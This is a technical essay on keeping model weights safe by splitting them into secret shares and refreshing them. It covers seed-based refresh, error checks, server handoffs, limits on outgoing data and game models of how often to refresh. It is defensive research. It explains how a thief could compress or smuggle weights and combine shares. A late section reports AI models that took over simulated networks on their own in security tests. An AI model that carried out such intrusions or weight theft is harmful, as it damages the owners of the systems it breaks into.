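4. The servers erase the seeds, the strings and the old shares.

For one weight, let r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the numbers that the three pairs produce. The masks are

- r₁₂ + r₁₃ on server 1,
- r₂₃ − r₁₂ on server 2,
- −r₁₃ − r₂₃ on server 3.

Each number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks add up to zero and the weight stays the same. This holds for any number of servers, since every string belongs to exactly one pair.

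Suppose the additive shares of a weight are 3, 12 and 7, which add up to 5 modulo 17, and the strings give r₁₂ = 4, r₁₃ = 9 and r₂₃ = 6. The masks are then 13, 2 and 2, and the new shares are 16, 14 and 9. Their sum is 39, which is again 5 modulo 17. A thief who combines the old shares of servers 1 and 2 with the new share of server 3 gets 3 + 12 + 9 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17 and differs from the weight by server 3's mask of 2.

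The whole refresh needs three seeds, or 48 bytes, plus encryption and signatures. Most of the work is now in generating the strings and rewriting the shares. Each server belongs to two pairs, so it generates 16 TB. A processor core with built-in AES instructions can produce a few gigabytes a second, so 64 cores would need a minute or two. Rewriting an 8 TB share on disk would take longer, about 13 minutes if the disks can read and write 10 GB/s at the same time. Manufacturers rate many data-centre disks for roughly one complete overwrite a day, so a weekly refresh would hardly wear them, but an hourly one would wear them out early. If the share is in the memory of a hundred accelerators, each one updates only its own 80 GB, probably in less than a minute.

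When the refresh uses seeds, only AES protects the weights from a thief who combines shares from different epochs, because a thief with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed. A thief still learns nothing from the shares of a single epoch, however much computing power they have. Seeds of 32 bytes would leave a wider margin against quantum computers and add almost no overhead.

An eavesdropper who hopes to break the link encryption later now has to record only a few bytes per refresh instead of terabytes. But one-time pads also become practical, because weekly 16-byte seeds use only about 2.5 kB of pad per link in three years. A courier could deliver all of it in one trip, although an intruder in a server could still copy the unused part.

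### Why the seeds have to be new, and have to go

If the servers used the same strings at every refresh, server 1's share in the example would rise by 13 each time. A thief who copied that share before and after one refresh could calculate the 13 and update the stolen share after every later refresh. Using a new stretch of the string each time wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the seed, because the seed determines the whole string. The servers therefore have to draw new seeds from new randomness and exchange them under keys that the thief doesn't have.

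An old seed is also much easier to overlook than an old share. If server 1 leaves its two seeds in a log file, an intruder who finds those 32 bytes can regenerate 16 TB of strings, subtract them from the current share and recover the complete share from the previous epoch. Crash reports and memory snapshots far too small to hold a share can hold every seed the server has used.

### Why Shamir shares need more seeds

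Pairs of servers can't refresh Shamir shares this way. The masks have to lie on a polynomial of degree at most t that is zero at x = 0. Such a polynomial can be zero at no more than t − 1 other points, unless it is zero everywhere. So if any share changes, at least n − t + 1 shares change, and every server whose share changes needs the seed.

For three servers with t = 1, this makes the refresh simpler, because a single seed known to all three is enough. The masks lie on a line through zero, so all three shares change. If the seed gives 6 for some weight, the servers add 6, 12 and 1 modulo 17, as in the first refresh of the line 5 + 3x. An intruder in any one server during the refresh learns the whole line of masks. This is also true of the 1995 refresh, and counting that server as compromised in both epochs accounts for it.

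With a higher threshold, one common seed is no longer safe. An intruder in a single server would learn every mask, and could then combine shares from t − 1 other servers before the refresh with shares from t − 1 different ones after it. The servers instead need a separate seed for every possible group of n − t + 1 servers. Each group's polynomial is x multiplied by (x − i) for every server i outside the group, and then by the number from the seed. Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Yuval Ishai described this kind of sharing from seeds in 2005. The number of seeds is

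C(n, t − 1),

and each server holds C(n − 1, t − 1) of them. For nine servers with t = 4, that is 84 seeds in total and 56 per server, so each server would generate 448 TB for every refresh of the example model. Additive sharing among nine servers needs only eight seeds per server. With 21 servers and t = 10, each server would hold 167,960 seeds, and sending the masks over the network would be far cheaper.

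Replicated sharing on three servers also needs only one common seed. The servers expand it into two strings, add one to the first part and the other to the second, and subtract both from the third.

| Sharing on three servers | Seeds | Each server generates | Each server rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, t = 2 | One per pair | 16 TB | 8 TB |
| Replicated, t = 1 | One for all three | 16 TB | 16 TB |
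| Shamir, t = 1 | One for all three | 8 TB | 8 TB |

### Catching a wrong mask

A server may apply a wrong mask because its memory is faulty, or because an intruder in another server gave it a different seed. If nobody notices the error before the servers erase the old shares, some of the weights are permanently changed.

With replicated sharing, detection is easy. Every part is on two servers, so the two can compare hashes of the new part before they erase the old one. With additive or Shamir shares, no two servers hold the same data, but they can use a random linear check, much like the test that GoSSamer applies to its masks:

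1. Once every server has calculated its masks, the servers jointly draw a public random seed and expand it into one coefficient per weight, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.
2. Each server multiplies every mask by the coefficient for that weight, adds up the results and announces the total.
3. For additive shares, the totals have to add up to zero. For Shamir shares, they have to lie on a polynomial of degree at most t that is zero at x = 0.

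The totals would reveal a little about the masks, so the servers add one extra mask, for a dummy weight, to prevent this. Each server reads its masks once more and announces only one number, however large the model is.

In an example with two weights, the coefficients are 3 and 7. The masks are 13, 2 and 2 for the first weight, as above, and 6, 2 and 9 for the second. Without the extra mask, the servers' totals are 13, 3 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 17. If server 2 applies a 3 instead of a 2 to the first weight, its total becomes 6 and the sum becomes 3, so the servers detect the error.

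Now let e₁, e₂ and so on be the errors in the weights. The check misses them only if

ρ₁e₁ + ρ₂e₂ + … = 0.

Modulo a prime p, every number except zero has an inverse, so if e₁ isn't zero, exactly one value of ρ₁ makes the sum zero for any choice of the other coefficients. The chance of missing the error is therefore 1/p. Zhang and colleagues use the primes 2³¹ − 1 and 2⁶¹ − 1 for neural networks. The check would miss about one bad refresh in two billion with the smaller prime and about one in two quintillion with the larger.

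The check is weaker modulo 2⁶⁴ because two nonzero numbers can have a product of zero. An error of 2⁶³ disappears whenever its coefficient is even, which happens half the time. Similarly, an error of 8 modulo 16 disappears with eight of the sixteen possible coefficients, while modulo 17 it disappears only with the coefficient 0. In general, if every error is a multiple of 2ᵛ and at least one isn't a multiple of 2ᵛ⁺¹, the check misses them with probability 1/2⁶⁴⁻ᵛ.

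However, the errors this check tends to miss are very large. With 18 fractional bits, an error with more than one chance in a million of passing changes a weight by at least 134 million, while most ordinary weights are smaller than 1. A test prompt would usually reveal such a change, unless it affected a weight the model rarely uses, such as one for an uncommon word. A subtle change, which a test prompt could easily miss, would almost never pass the check.

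The servers can also repeat the check with different coefficients. Forty repetitions bring the chance of missing an error below one in a trillion, and a server can calculate all forty totals in one pass over its masks. Or the servers can use a larger modulus, such as 2¹⁰⁴, but each number then takes 13 bytes instead of 8. *Lightweight Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing with Optimal Resilience* (Shoup and Smart, 2024) presents a way to share secrets with built-in checks that works modulo powers of a prime, including 2⁶⁴, as well as in fields.

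This kind of check cannot catch an intruder who applies the wrong mask but announces the total for the right one. The intruder could do the same damage by altering that server's share on any other day. With Shamir or replicated sharing, the honest servers still have enough correct shares to recover the weights, but with additive sharing the weights are lost unless the servers also store shares of an authentication tag for each weight, which at least doubles the storage.

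### The general protocols at this scale

The recent handoff protocols would be far slower than a refresh from seeds. If each weight were a separate secret, handing off a trillion weights would take about 76 years at the rate that Xing and colleagues measured for 30,000 secrets and committees of 31. The protocol of Bandarupalli and colleagues, with batches of 100,000, would take up to 19 years.

These figures are only a rough guide to scale. The batches are independent, so the servers can process many at once. Xing and colleagues also wrote their code largely in Python and used numbers of about 255 bits, four times as long as the weights need. Even with the same code, about 55,000 virtual processors at each of the 31 sites, instead of two, could in principle finish the refresh in a day. That is a lot of hardware for a refresh, but a company that trains trillion-weight models has large data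 centres.

The servers would also have to send a lot of data. When Xing and colleagues measured just the first step, in which one server shares secrets with a committee of 16, the committee sent 15.1 kB per secret. For a trillion weights, that is 15,100 TB, which would take about 21 hours with every server sending at 100 gigabits per second. Larger batches would reduce the traffic somewhat. An independent benchmark, *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing* (2026), found a similar speed for that step, around 1,000 secrets per second. When the sharing server cheated, the speed hardly fell, but processor time rose almost ninefold.

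A company would rarely need to run such a protocol on its weights. For a refresh with Shamir shares and t = 1, the servers only have to agree on one seed. They can use the slow, robust protocol for those few bytes and then expand the seed locally. If all the honest servers have the same seed, their new shares are consistent, whatever the compromised server does with its own.

The closest published work on moving model-sized data between committees is about training models. In *DMM*, Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2025) studied federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together without handing over their data. The devices add random noise to their updates to protect their users. Each group of devices passes shares of earlier noise to the next group so that less noise is needed.

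They use packed sharing in both directions. Suppose the old committee holds k polynomials, each hiding k numbers, so that every old member has k shares, one from each polynomial. Each old member packs its k shares into a single new polynomial and sends one value of it to each new member. The new members combine the values they receive, using the usual public weights, to get packed shares of the original numbers. A committee of n thus sends n² values for every k² secrets instead of for every secret.

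With 64 devices per committee, this reduced the traffic per device in each training step from 2.13 TB to 4.68 GB, and the calculation took 7.69 seconds. A version that combines the noise differently needed 25.1 MB. One training run had 2,052 steps, so the method has to run far more often than a weekly refresh would.

If 64 servers held the trillion-weight model with 32 weights per polynomial, each would store 250 GB. A handoff would transfer four numbers per weight, or 500 GB per server, which would take 40 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Fewer than 16 servers could be compromised or offline at once. But language-model systems run on two or three servers. Bienstock and colleagues also allow a cheating device to add errors to the result, as long as the errors don't depend on the secret data. Such errors don't harm users' privacy, but in a served model they could sabotage its output, so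 the servers would also need a check for them.

### Moving to a new server

In the simplest handoff, a new server has to receive a complete share. Suppose three servers hold a weight in replicated sharing with the parts 3, 12 and 7, and the third server, which holds the 7 and the 3, breaks down. The other two agree on a seed and refresh the parts to, say, 7, 4 and 11. The first server then sends the new server the new first part, 7, and the second sends it the new third part, 11. For the example model, the new server receives 16 TB, which takes 21 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. It never receives the old parts, and the handoff doesn't require the failed server.

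Seeds can replace part of this data, because each part of a share looks random by itself. The two remaining servers each choose a seed and send it to the new server, which expands the two seeds into its two parts. Each remaining server also expands its own seed, subtracts the result from the old part that only it holds, and sends the difference to the other. Both then add the two differences to the part they both hold. They send 8 TB in each direction at the same time, so the handoff takes 11 minutes instead of 21, and the new server receives only 32 bytes.

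The saving is greater if the whole committee changes. In plain resharing of additive shares, each of three old servers sends 8 TB to each of three new ones, for a total of 72 TB. With seeds, each old server sends a seed to two of the new servers and sends the third its share minus the two strings expanded from those seeds. If each old server picks a different new server for the full-size message, every new server receives about 8 TB and the total is about 24 TB.

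During the handoff, generating a share from seeds makes the share as easy to steal as the seeds. Until the new server in the first example erases its seeds, an intruder can steal its entire 16 TB share by sending out a 32-byte message.

### Refreshing while the model answers

The simplest way to refresh a served model's shares is to stop answering queries until the refresh is done. If that takes 13 minutes a week, the service would be unavailable about 0.13% of the time. But this isn't practical over a slow link, where the servers would need days to send the masks.

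To avoid the pause, the servers can refresh one layer at a time. If the model has a hundred layers of equal size, an additive share of one layer is 80 GB, so each server needs that much extra space instead of another 8 TB. The servers calculate their new shares of a layer in the background and all switch to them at an agreed point, even partway through an answer. Layers can be in different epochs for a while, but for security purposes the old epoch ends only when the servers have erased their old shares of the last layer.

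The servers have to replace other data besides the weight shares. *CryptGNN* (2025), a system for running graph neural networks on shares, saves traffic by using the same secret mask B for the weights Y in every request. The servers reveal the masked weights, V = Y − B, once and keep them. Anyone who has V and learns B can add them to get the weights. Suppose a weight is 5 and B is 9, so V is 13 modulo 17. If the servers refresh the shares of the 5 but not those of the 9, a thief can collect the shares of B one server at a time, then add 13 to get 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The servers therefore have to refresh the shares of B as well, or choose a new B and recalculate V.

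Stored intermediate results can also reveal the weights. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which splits a model between a trusted and an untrusted machine, notes that anyone who knows a layer's input and output has a linear equation for its weights. For a layer with 8,192 inputs, about 8,192 independent examples are enough to recover the whole weight matrix, and a few long conversations contain that many tokens. Servers that save shares of intermediate results, for instance so that a user can continue a conversation later, need to refresh or erase those shares whenever they refresh the weight shares.

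The material that servers prepare in advance may take up the most storage. Fast two-server systems use function secret sharing, in which each server has a key that turns a masked input into its share of a function's result. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) puts this material at 17.1 GB per query for BERT-Base and 256 GB for LLaMA2-7B. The keys for one LLaMA2-7B query are therefore more than four times as large as an additive share of the model.

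A thief who collects both servers' function-secret-sharing keys for one query, even months apart, can work out the masks. If the thief also has a record of the masked values the servers exchanged, they can recover the intermediate results and, from enough of those, the weights. The servers can refresh prepared multiplication triples by adding masks from seeds, because triples are ordinary shares. The keys have a different structure, so the servers have to erase them and get new ones. In tests by Ma and colleagues, generating the 65.7 GB of keys for one query to GPT-Neo took 4.35 seconds, so a company could keep just a short queue of keys and discard it at every refresh. The dealer that generates the keys knows every mask, so the company would have to protect it at least as well as the servers.

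### Bulk transfers and limits on outgoing data

A common proposal for protecting weights that aren't split is to restrict how much data can leave the data centre. Model weights are much larger than the text that users receive, so a thief who has to hide them in ordinary traffic needs a long time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the number of days as

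T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

Here M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction of it that remains after compression. E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the fraction of the output in which the thief can hide data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

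Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than a company that has to run them can, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. They concluded that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 could shorten a theft from months to days.

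Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, reduce the space for hidden data instead. A separate machine reruns the model with the same random seed and checks that the output is what the model would have produced. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the output could carry stolen data. With about 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

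Splitting the weights makes this kind of theft harder. Without splitting, the example model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, and compression by a factor of 16 reduces it to 125 GB. A thief smuggling out 5 GB a day needs 25 days and, if the daily chance of discovery is 1%, succeeds 78% of the time. Shares look like noise, so the thief can't compress them in this way, but can leave out some of the bits. If all the weights lie between −2 and 2, the lowest 20 of the 64 bits in each share are enough to recover them, because the last digits of a sum depend only on the last digits of the numbers added. The three parts then total 7.5 TB, which takes 1,500 days to smuggle out, and the chance of success is less than one in a million.

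This advantage disappears if the thief can combine the parts inside one server and compress the result. The links between the servers have more than enough capacity to move the parts. In Zhao and Fang's tests, producing a single token took more than twice the traffic that two machines would need to refresh a model of that size by exchanging masks. A daily limit suited to users' text would stop the model from running if it applied between the servers. The company therefore needs a tight limit on traffic to the outside world and a generous one on traffic between the servers.

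Inspecting the messages between servers helps little, because nearly all of them look random. An intruder in server 1 could replace the masks meant for server 2 with server 1's own share, and server 2 couldn't tell the difference. If the intruder also tapped the cable between the two providers, they could decrypt the recording with server 1's keys and obtain the complete share, even though server 1 had sent the expected amount of data to the expected address. When the servers refresh from seeds, an intruder can smuggle out only a few bytes per refresh this way. Seeds also suit a model in storage, for which the servers can block all large transfers. Under a limit of 1 TB a day, sending the masks for the example model would take 16 days, so a weekly refresh would be possible only with seeds.

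While the model is running, the intruder can do the same with the random masks used in the model's multiplications. Rinberg and colleagues' check doesn't prevent this, since it examines only the answers that go to users. The check also reruns the model, so the machine doing it needs the weights. A company that splits its weights would have to give that machine a complete copy, which defeats the purpose of splitting them, or run the check on shares too, which would take the same enormous resources as producing the original answer.

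Even with seeds, a handoff sends terabytes of random-looking data to a machine that has never received any before, which looks just like theft to a monitoring system. If the company lifts the limit for every handoff, an intruder who can announce a false new server will receive a valid share through the approved channel. Each remaining server should therefore check the new server's identity against an approval signed by several people, and the network should allow the transfer only to the approved server's address, for the expected number of bytes, and until the handoff ends.

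## How often to refresh: from the game models of 2012 to the intrusions of 2026

With seeds, a company can refresh even a very large model in minutes, so it could refresh monthly, weekly or nightly. A rough calculation, made here for illustration and not taken from published work, gives a first idea of how much the frequency matters.

Suppose n servers hold the shares, with threshold t. Intruders break into each server independently, on average r times a year, copy its share and are gone before the next refresh. An epoch lasts T years, and the company serves the model for L years. The chance that intruders get into a given server during one epoch is then

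p = 1 − e^(−rT),

which is close to rT when rT is small. The thief can rebuild the weights if intruders get into more than t servers in the same epoch. The chance of this in any one epoch is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from t + 1 to n.

There are L/T epochs, so the risk over the whole service is 1 − (1 − P)^(L/T). When p is small, nearly all of P comes from the case of exactly t + 1 servers, and the lifetime risk is roughly

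C(n, t + 1) × L × r^(t+1) × T^t.

Halving the epoch therefore halves the risk when t = 1 and divides it by sixteen when t = 4. In the table below, each server is broken into once every two years on average, and the service runs for three years.

| | No refresh | Monthly refresh | Weekly refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 servers, t = 1 | 87% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 servers, t = 2 | 92% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 9 servers, t = 4 | 97% | 0.04% | 0.0002% |

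Larger committees do far better with refresh but slightly worse without it. Over three years, intruders have a 78% chance of getting into each server, so without refresh they can expect to collect about seven of nine shares, and they need only five. But language-model systems that run on shares use two to four servers, so for now the lower rows apply mainly to models in storage.

The break-in rate is a guess. The model also assumes that break-ins are random and independent, and that no intruder stays past a refresh.

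### A game for one server

A real thief chooses when to attack and whether the attack is worth the effort. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013; first published online in 2012) models these choices as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move takes effort. The attacker's move is a break-in, and the defender's might be to reinstall the server. A player finds out who has control only by making a move.

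Each player's payoff is the fraction of time in control minus the cost of the moves. If both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, the payoffs are easy to work out. Let the defender make α₀ moves a day and the attacker α₁, with α₁ no larger than α₀. The attacker moves during a fraction α₁/α₀ of the defender's intervals, and then keeps control for half an interval on average. If a move costs the defender as much as k₀ days of control and the attacker as much as k₁ days, the payoffs are

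- defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀,
- attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁.

The attacker can gain only if the defender's interval, 1/α₀, is longer than 2k₁. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rates at which neither player can gain by changing their own rate alone. If the defender's moves are cheaper, it is

α₀ = 1/(2k₁), α₁ = k₀/(2k₁²).

Suppose reinstalling a server takes resources that the defender values at one day of control, and a break-in takes resources that the attacker values at twenty. In equilibrium, the defender reinstalls every 40 days and the attacker breaks in every 800 days. The attacker has control 2.5% of the time, which exactly offsets the resources used on break-ins. If the defender reinstalls a little more often, the attacker does best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make their own moves take as few resources as possible, for example by running servers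 as virtual machines, which software can rebuild from a clean copy.

The game is meant to model attackers who want lasting control rather than a one-time mission. Stealing weights is a one-time mission, because a thief who holds t + 1 matching shares for a moment can keep the model forever. An equilibrium in which the attacker has control 2.5% of the time would be a good result for a web server but a complete loss for a model. The thief also gains the value of the whole model rather than a few weeks of control, so it might take much higher costs to make the thief give up.

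### Games for several servers

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to several resources. In one version, the attacker has to control all of them at once, as with additive shares. In the other, controlling one is enough, as when a company stores a complete copy of the model on every server.

An attacker who needs to control all the resources at once gains a lot by moving on them together. Suppose both players move at random times, on average equally often on each resource. An attacker who treats each resource separately controls all of three resources one eighth of the time, and all of ten about a thousandth of the time. If the attacker always moves on all the resources together, these fractions rise to one quarter and one eleventh.

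This weakens the rough model's result. With three servers and weekly refresh, a thief who breaks in at random needs about 104 break-ins on average before two fall in the same week. But a thief who has found a way into one server can wait until there is a way into another and use both on the same day, so two break-ins are enough however often the company refreshes the shares.

Laszka and colleagues advise defenders to update resources at different times when the attacker needs all of them, and together when the attacker needs only one. A company can follow the first piece of advice by cleaning its servers at different times, but every honest server has to take part in a refresh at the same time.

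*Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) covers the case in between, in which the attacker needs t + 1 of n servers. In one version of the game, the defender recovers a single server per move. This doesn't fit secret sharing well, because a share copied from a server still works after the company cleans that server. In the other version, the defender resets all servers at once, which corresponds to cleaning every server and then refreshing the shares.

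Let the attacker break into servers at a total rate λ, and let the defender reset them at rate μ, both at random times. The next event is then a break-in with probability λ/(λ + μ). The attacker needs t + 1 break-ins in a row without a reset, so the fraction of time in control is

(λ/(λ + μ))^(t+1).

If a break-in costs a and a full reset costs d, both measured against the value of control, the equilibrium depends on their ratio, ρ = a/d:

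μ = (t + 1)ρ / (d(1 + ρ)^(t+2)), λ = μ/ρ.

This equilibrium exists only if ρ is less than 1/t. If a break-in costs more than 1/t of a full reset, the attacker stays out and the defender needs only a minimal rate of resets. That threshold is the full cost of a reset when t = 1 and a quarter of it when t = 4. If t = 1 and a break-in costs half as much as a reset, the attacker is in control 44% of the time. The defender accepts this because more frequent resets would cost more than they gained. That trade-off again makes no sense for a secret that a thief has to obtain only once.

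The number of servers affects this result only through the cost of a reset. Leslie and colleagues found that the defender does best when the attacker must compromise every server (n = t + 1). But their game leaves out the risk of losing data, so spare servers have no value in it, even though a company without a backup needs them.

Adding servers also reliably drives the attacker out only if the work of a reset grows more slowly than the number of servers. Refreshing additive shares from seeds doesn't meet this condition, because each of the n servers generates n − 1 strings and the total work grows roughly as n². In practice, cleaning the servers may take more work than generating the strings, but automation can keep the cleaning work low.

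*Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2017) gives each server its own costs, since real servers differ, for example in their operating systems. If ρⱼ is the cost of breaking into server j divided by the cost of cleaning it, the defender controls that server for a fraction ρⱼ/(1 + ρⱼ) of the time in equilibrium. An attacker who needs every server gives up if these fractions add up to more than 1. For example, one server that costs nine times as much to break into as to clean contributes 0.9, and two servers that each cost a tenth as much to break into as to clean contribute about 0.09 each, so the total is about 1.08 and the attacker gives up.

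An attacker who needs only two of three servers can avoid the strongest one. Leslie and colleagues give an example with cost ratios between 0.70 and 0.79. By their formulas, the attacker holds at least two servers about 60% of the time, and the defender's payoff is barely above zero. With ratios near 0.5, the payoff falls below zero, and in simulations the defender kept dropping out of the game and coming back. Each simulated player learned by counting the other's past moves, which a company can't do for break-ins it hasn't noticed.

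### How long intruders stay

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, reports each year how long intruders go unnoticed. In its 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days overall, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

Some intruders stay much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that suspected China-linked groups installed at American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. These intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. In many cases the victims had already deleted the logs from the time of the break-in, so nobody could tell how it happened.

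Weight theft resembles espionage more than ransomware, whose operators must reveal themselves to collect a ransom, so 122 days is probably a better guide than 14. The true figures may be higher, because the statistics omit undiscovered intruders. Removing an intruder after discovery also takes time.

An intruder who stays in a server through a refresh receives the new share along with the server. Suppose every intruder stays for a time D. If t = 1, a second break-in at another server succeeds if it comes before the end of the epoch in which the first intruder leaves. On average, that moment comes D + T/2 after the first break-in. Either server may be the first, so the lifetime risk, as long as it is small, is roughly

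C(n, 2) × L × r² × (T + 2D).

A shorter epoch reduces T but not D. The table gives the risk for three servers with t = 1 and the same break-in rate as before, calculated without the small-risk approximation.

| How long each intruder stays | Monthly refresh | Weekly refresh | Daily refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only long enough to copy the share | 16% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 14 days | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| 122 days | 62% | 60% | 59% |
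| 393 days | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Moving from weekly to daily refresh lowers the risk by three percentage points if intruders stay for 14 days, but makes almost no difference if they stay for 122 days. If they stay for more than a year, even daily refresh only reduces the risk from 87% to 79%. A higher threshold helps more, at least against short stays. With nine servers, t = 4 and stays of 14 days, very frequent refresh reduces the risk to about one in 8,000.

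Reinstalling every server before each refresh would limit an intruder's stay on any server to one epoch, but the BRICKSTORM intrusions show how this might fail. The intruders changed startup scripts so that the backdoor ran again after every restart, and they typically kept two or more other compromised devices in reserve. In one case, they planted a new copy after the victim had begun to investigate, with a timer that kept it silent for months. Kutscher reports that the backdoor routinely survives standard clean-up.

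If each weekly cleaning had a 50% chance of removing an intruder, the average stay would be ten and a half days. But the cleanings are unlikely to fail independently, because an intruder who hides in a network device beside the server, or who has an administrator's password, can return after every reinstallation.

### One flaw in every server

A flaw that all the servers share lets an intruder into all of them in the same epoch. If attackers find and use such a flaw c times a year on average, this adds a risk of 1 − e^(−cL), which doesn't depend on T. If it happens once in 50 years, the added risk over three years is about 6%, more than the whole risk in the weekly example.

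In that case, only one in 25 break-ins at each server comes from a shared flaw. The total risk is then about 9% with weekly refresh and about 6% with daily refresh. No refresh schedule could reduce it much below 6%.

Installing updates promptly can't rule out such attacks because, according to Kutscher, the first attack on a flaw comes an average of seven days before the fix is released. Software flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of the intrusions.

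Different software on each server makes a shared flaw less likely. To limit the damage from any single flaw, no more than t servers should run the same version of anything an attacker can reach. With three servers and t = 1, all three have to run different versions. With nine servers and t = 4, three versions on three servers each are enough. But two flaws in the same epoch would then expose six shares, and a thief needs only five. If each version is equally likely to have a flaw, the nine servers are therefore no safer against such flaws than three servers with t = 1.

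The servers can fairly easily run different operating systems, but it is harder to give them different accelerator drivers, different programs for running the model on shares, and different refresh programs. A company could commission a second and third version of the refresh program, but every version has to follow the same protocol, so a flaw in the protocol would affect them all.

Shared administration can defeat this protection. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders consistently targeted vCenter, a program from which administrators control many virtual machines. In at least two cases, they used it to copy entire servers, including password vaults. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. If one such program managed all the weight servers, an intruder could copy every share from the same epoch in one night. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*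 (2026) advises companies to isolate such management systems and separate them from the company's ordinary user accounts.

Three cloud providers therefore don't count as three separate servers if one employee's account can log in to all of them, or if one automated system installs software on all of them. The company needs separate administrators, each with access to at most t servers, and separate systems for installing updates. An administrator might also be the thief, or help one. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the periodic version of the one-server game to include such insiders.

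Cleaning and refreshing the servers takes longer when separate teams administer them, because the teams have to coordinate. Given the figures above, a company that refreshes weekly gains more by separating its administrators than by refreshing daily.

### Attacks run by AI

The break-in rate r may also be rising. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened, and the testers had not planted a way in. But nobody was defending it during the test, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

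AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks improved quickly in 2026. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in six.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% in tests of evading detection, compared with 51% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that AI is so far increasing the number of break-ins more than the time intruders can stay hidden.

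Criminals already use such tools. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. A company that guards its weight servers well may therefore see a much smaller rise than the average business.

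In the rough model, the risk grows as r^(t+1), where r is the rate of break-ins. If break-ins became ten times as frequent, the risk with three servers and weekly refresh would rise from 4% to 98%, and the company would have to refresh a hundred times as often, about every 100 minutes, to bring it back to 4%. With nine servers and t = 4, the same increase in break-ins would raise the risk with weekly refresh to 9%, and refreshing about every nine hours would return it to its earlier level.

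Cheap attacks also make it harder to drive the attacker out. Suppose a break-in costs $168, as in the Institute's test, a full reset costs $1,000, and both sides value control equally. By the threshold game's formula, the attacker then gives up only if t is at least 6. An attacker with many AI agents can also work on all the servers at once, so break-ins may become more frequent and less independent.

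Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do and to search logs for intruders. If this shortened intruders' stays, frequent refresh would be more useful, as the first two rows of the last table indicate.

### The shortest useful epoch

A server that intruders control during a refresh counts as compromised in the epochs before and after it, so a slow refresh adds risk. If a refresh takes time R and t = 1, the risk is proportional to T + 2R instead of T, even if every intruder leaves as soon as it has copied a share.

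For the trillion-weight model on three servers, a refresh from seeds takes about 13 minutes when the shares are on disk, which hardly changes the risk. Sending the masks over a slow link takes 3.7 days, which would raise the risk under a weekly refresh from 4% to between 8% and 9%. Even if the servers started each refresh as soon as the last one ended, the risk would be almost 7%.

When the servers refresh their shares using seeds, disk wear and cleaning time limit how short an epoch can be. Disk wear rules out refreshing much more than once a day. Cleaning takes longer than refreshing. With replicated sharing, restoring the shares of three wiped servers in turn takes about an hour on a fast link, plus the time to reinstall their software. A nightly cycle of cleaning and refreshing would be possible on such links.

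Refreshing the shares more often would be worthwhile only if cleaning the servers removed the intruders. A company that takes two weeks to find intruders and can't reliably remove them sooner gets most of the available benefit from a weekly refresh.

### Fixed schedules and refresh on suspicion

Van Dijk and colleagues proved that regular intervals beat random ones with the same average when the attacker learns nothing about the defender's moves. They do badly if the attacker can see the defender's last move, because the attacker can then strike immediately after each one. An intruder in any weight server sees every refresh, so the company has to expect an attacker of this second kind. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a defender in the same position, whose moves are visible while the attacker's are hidden.

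The remedy in the one-server game is to move at completely random times, so that the time since the last move doesn't help predict the next. For shares, random timing helps against fast thieves but hurts against slow ones. Suppose a thief steals one share right after a refresh and needs five days to reach a second server. The thief always succeeds if the shares are refreshed every seven days, but only 49% of the time if the intervals are completely random and average seven days. A thief who needs ten days always fails against the fixed schedule but succeeds 24% of the time against the random one.

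If break-ins happen at random times, irregular epochs are riskier than fixed ones of the same average length, because long epochs add more risk than short ones remove. With t = 1, the risk depends on the average of T², which is twice as large for completely random intervals as for fixed ones. The 4% risk with weekly refresh would become about 8%. With t = 4, the risk would be 120 times as large as with fixed intervals.

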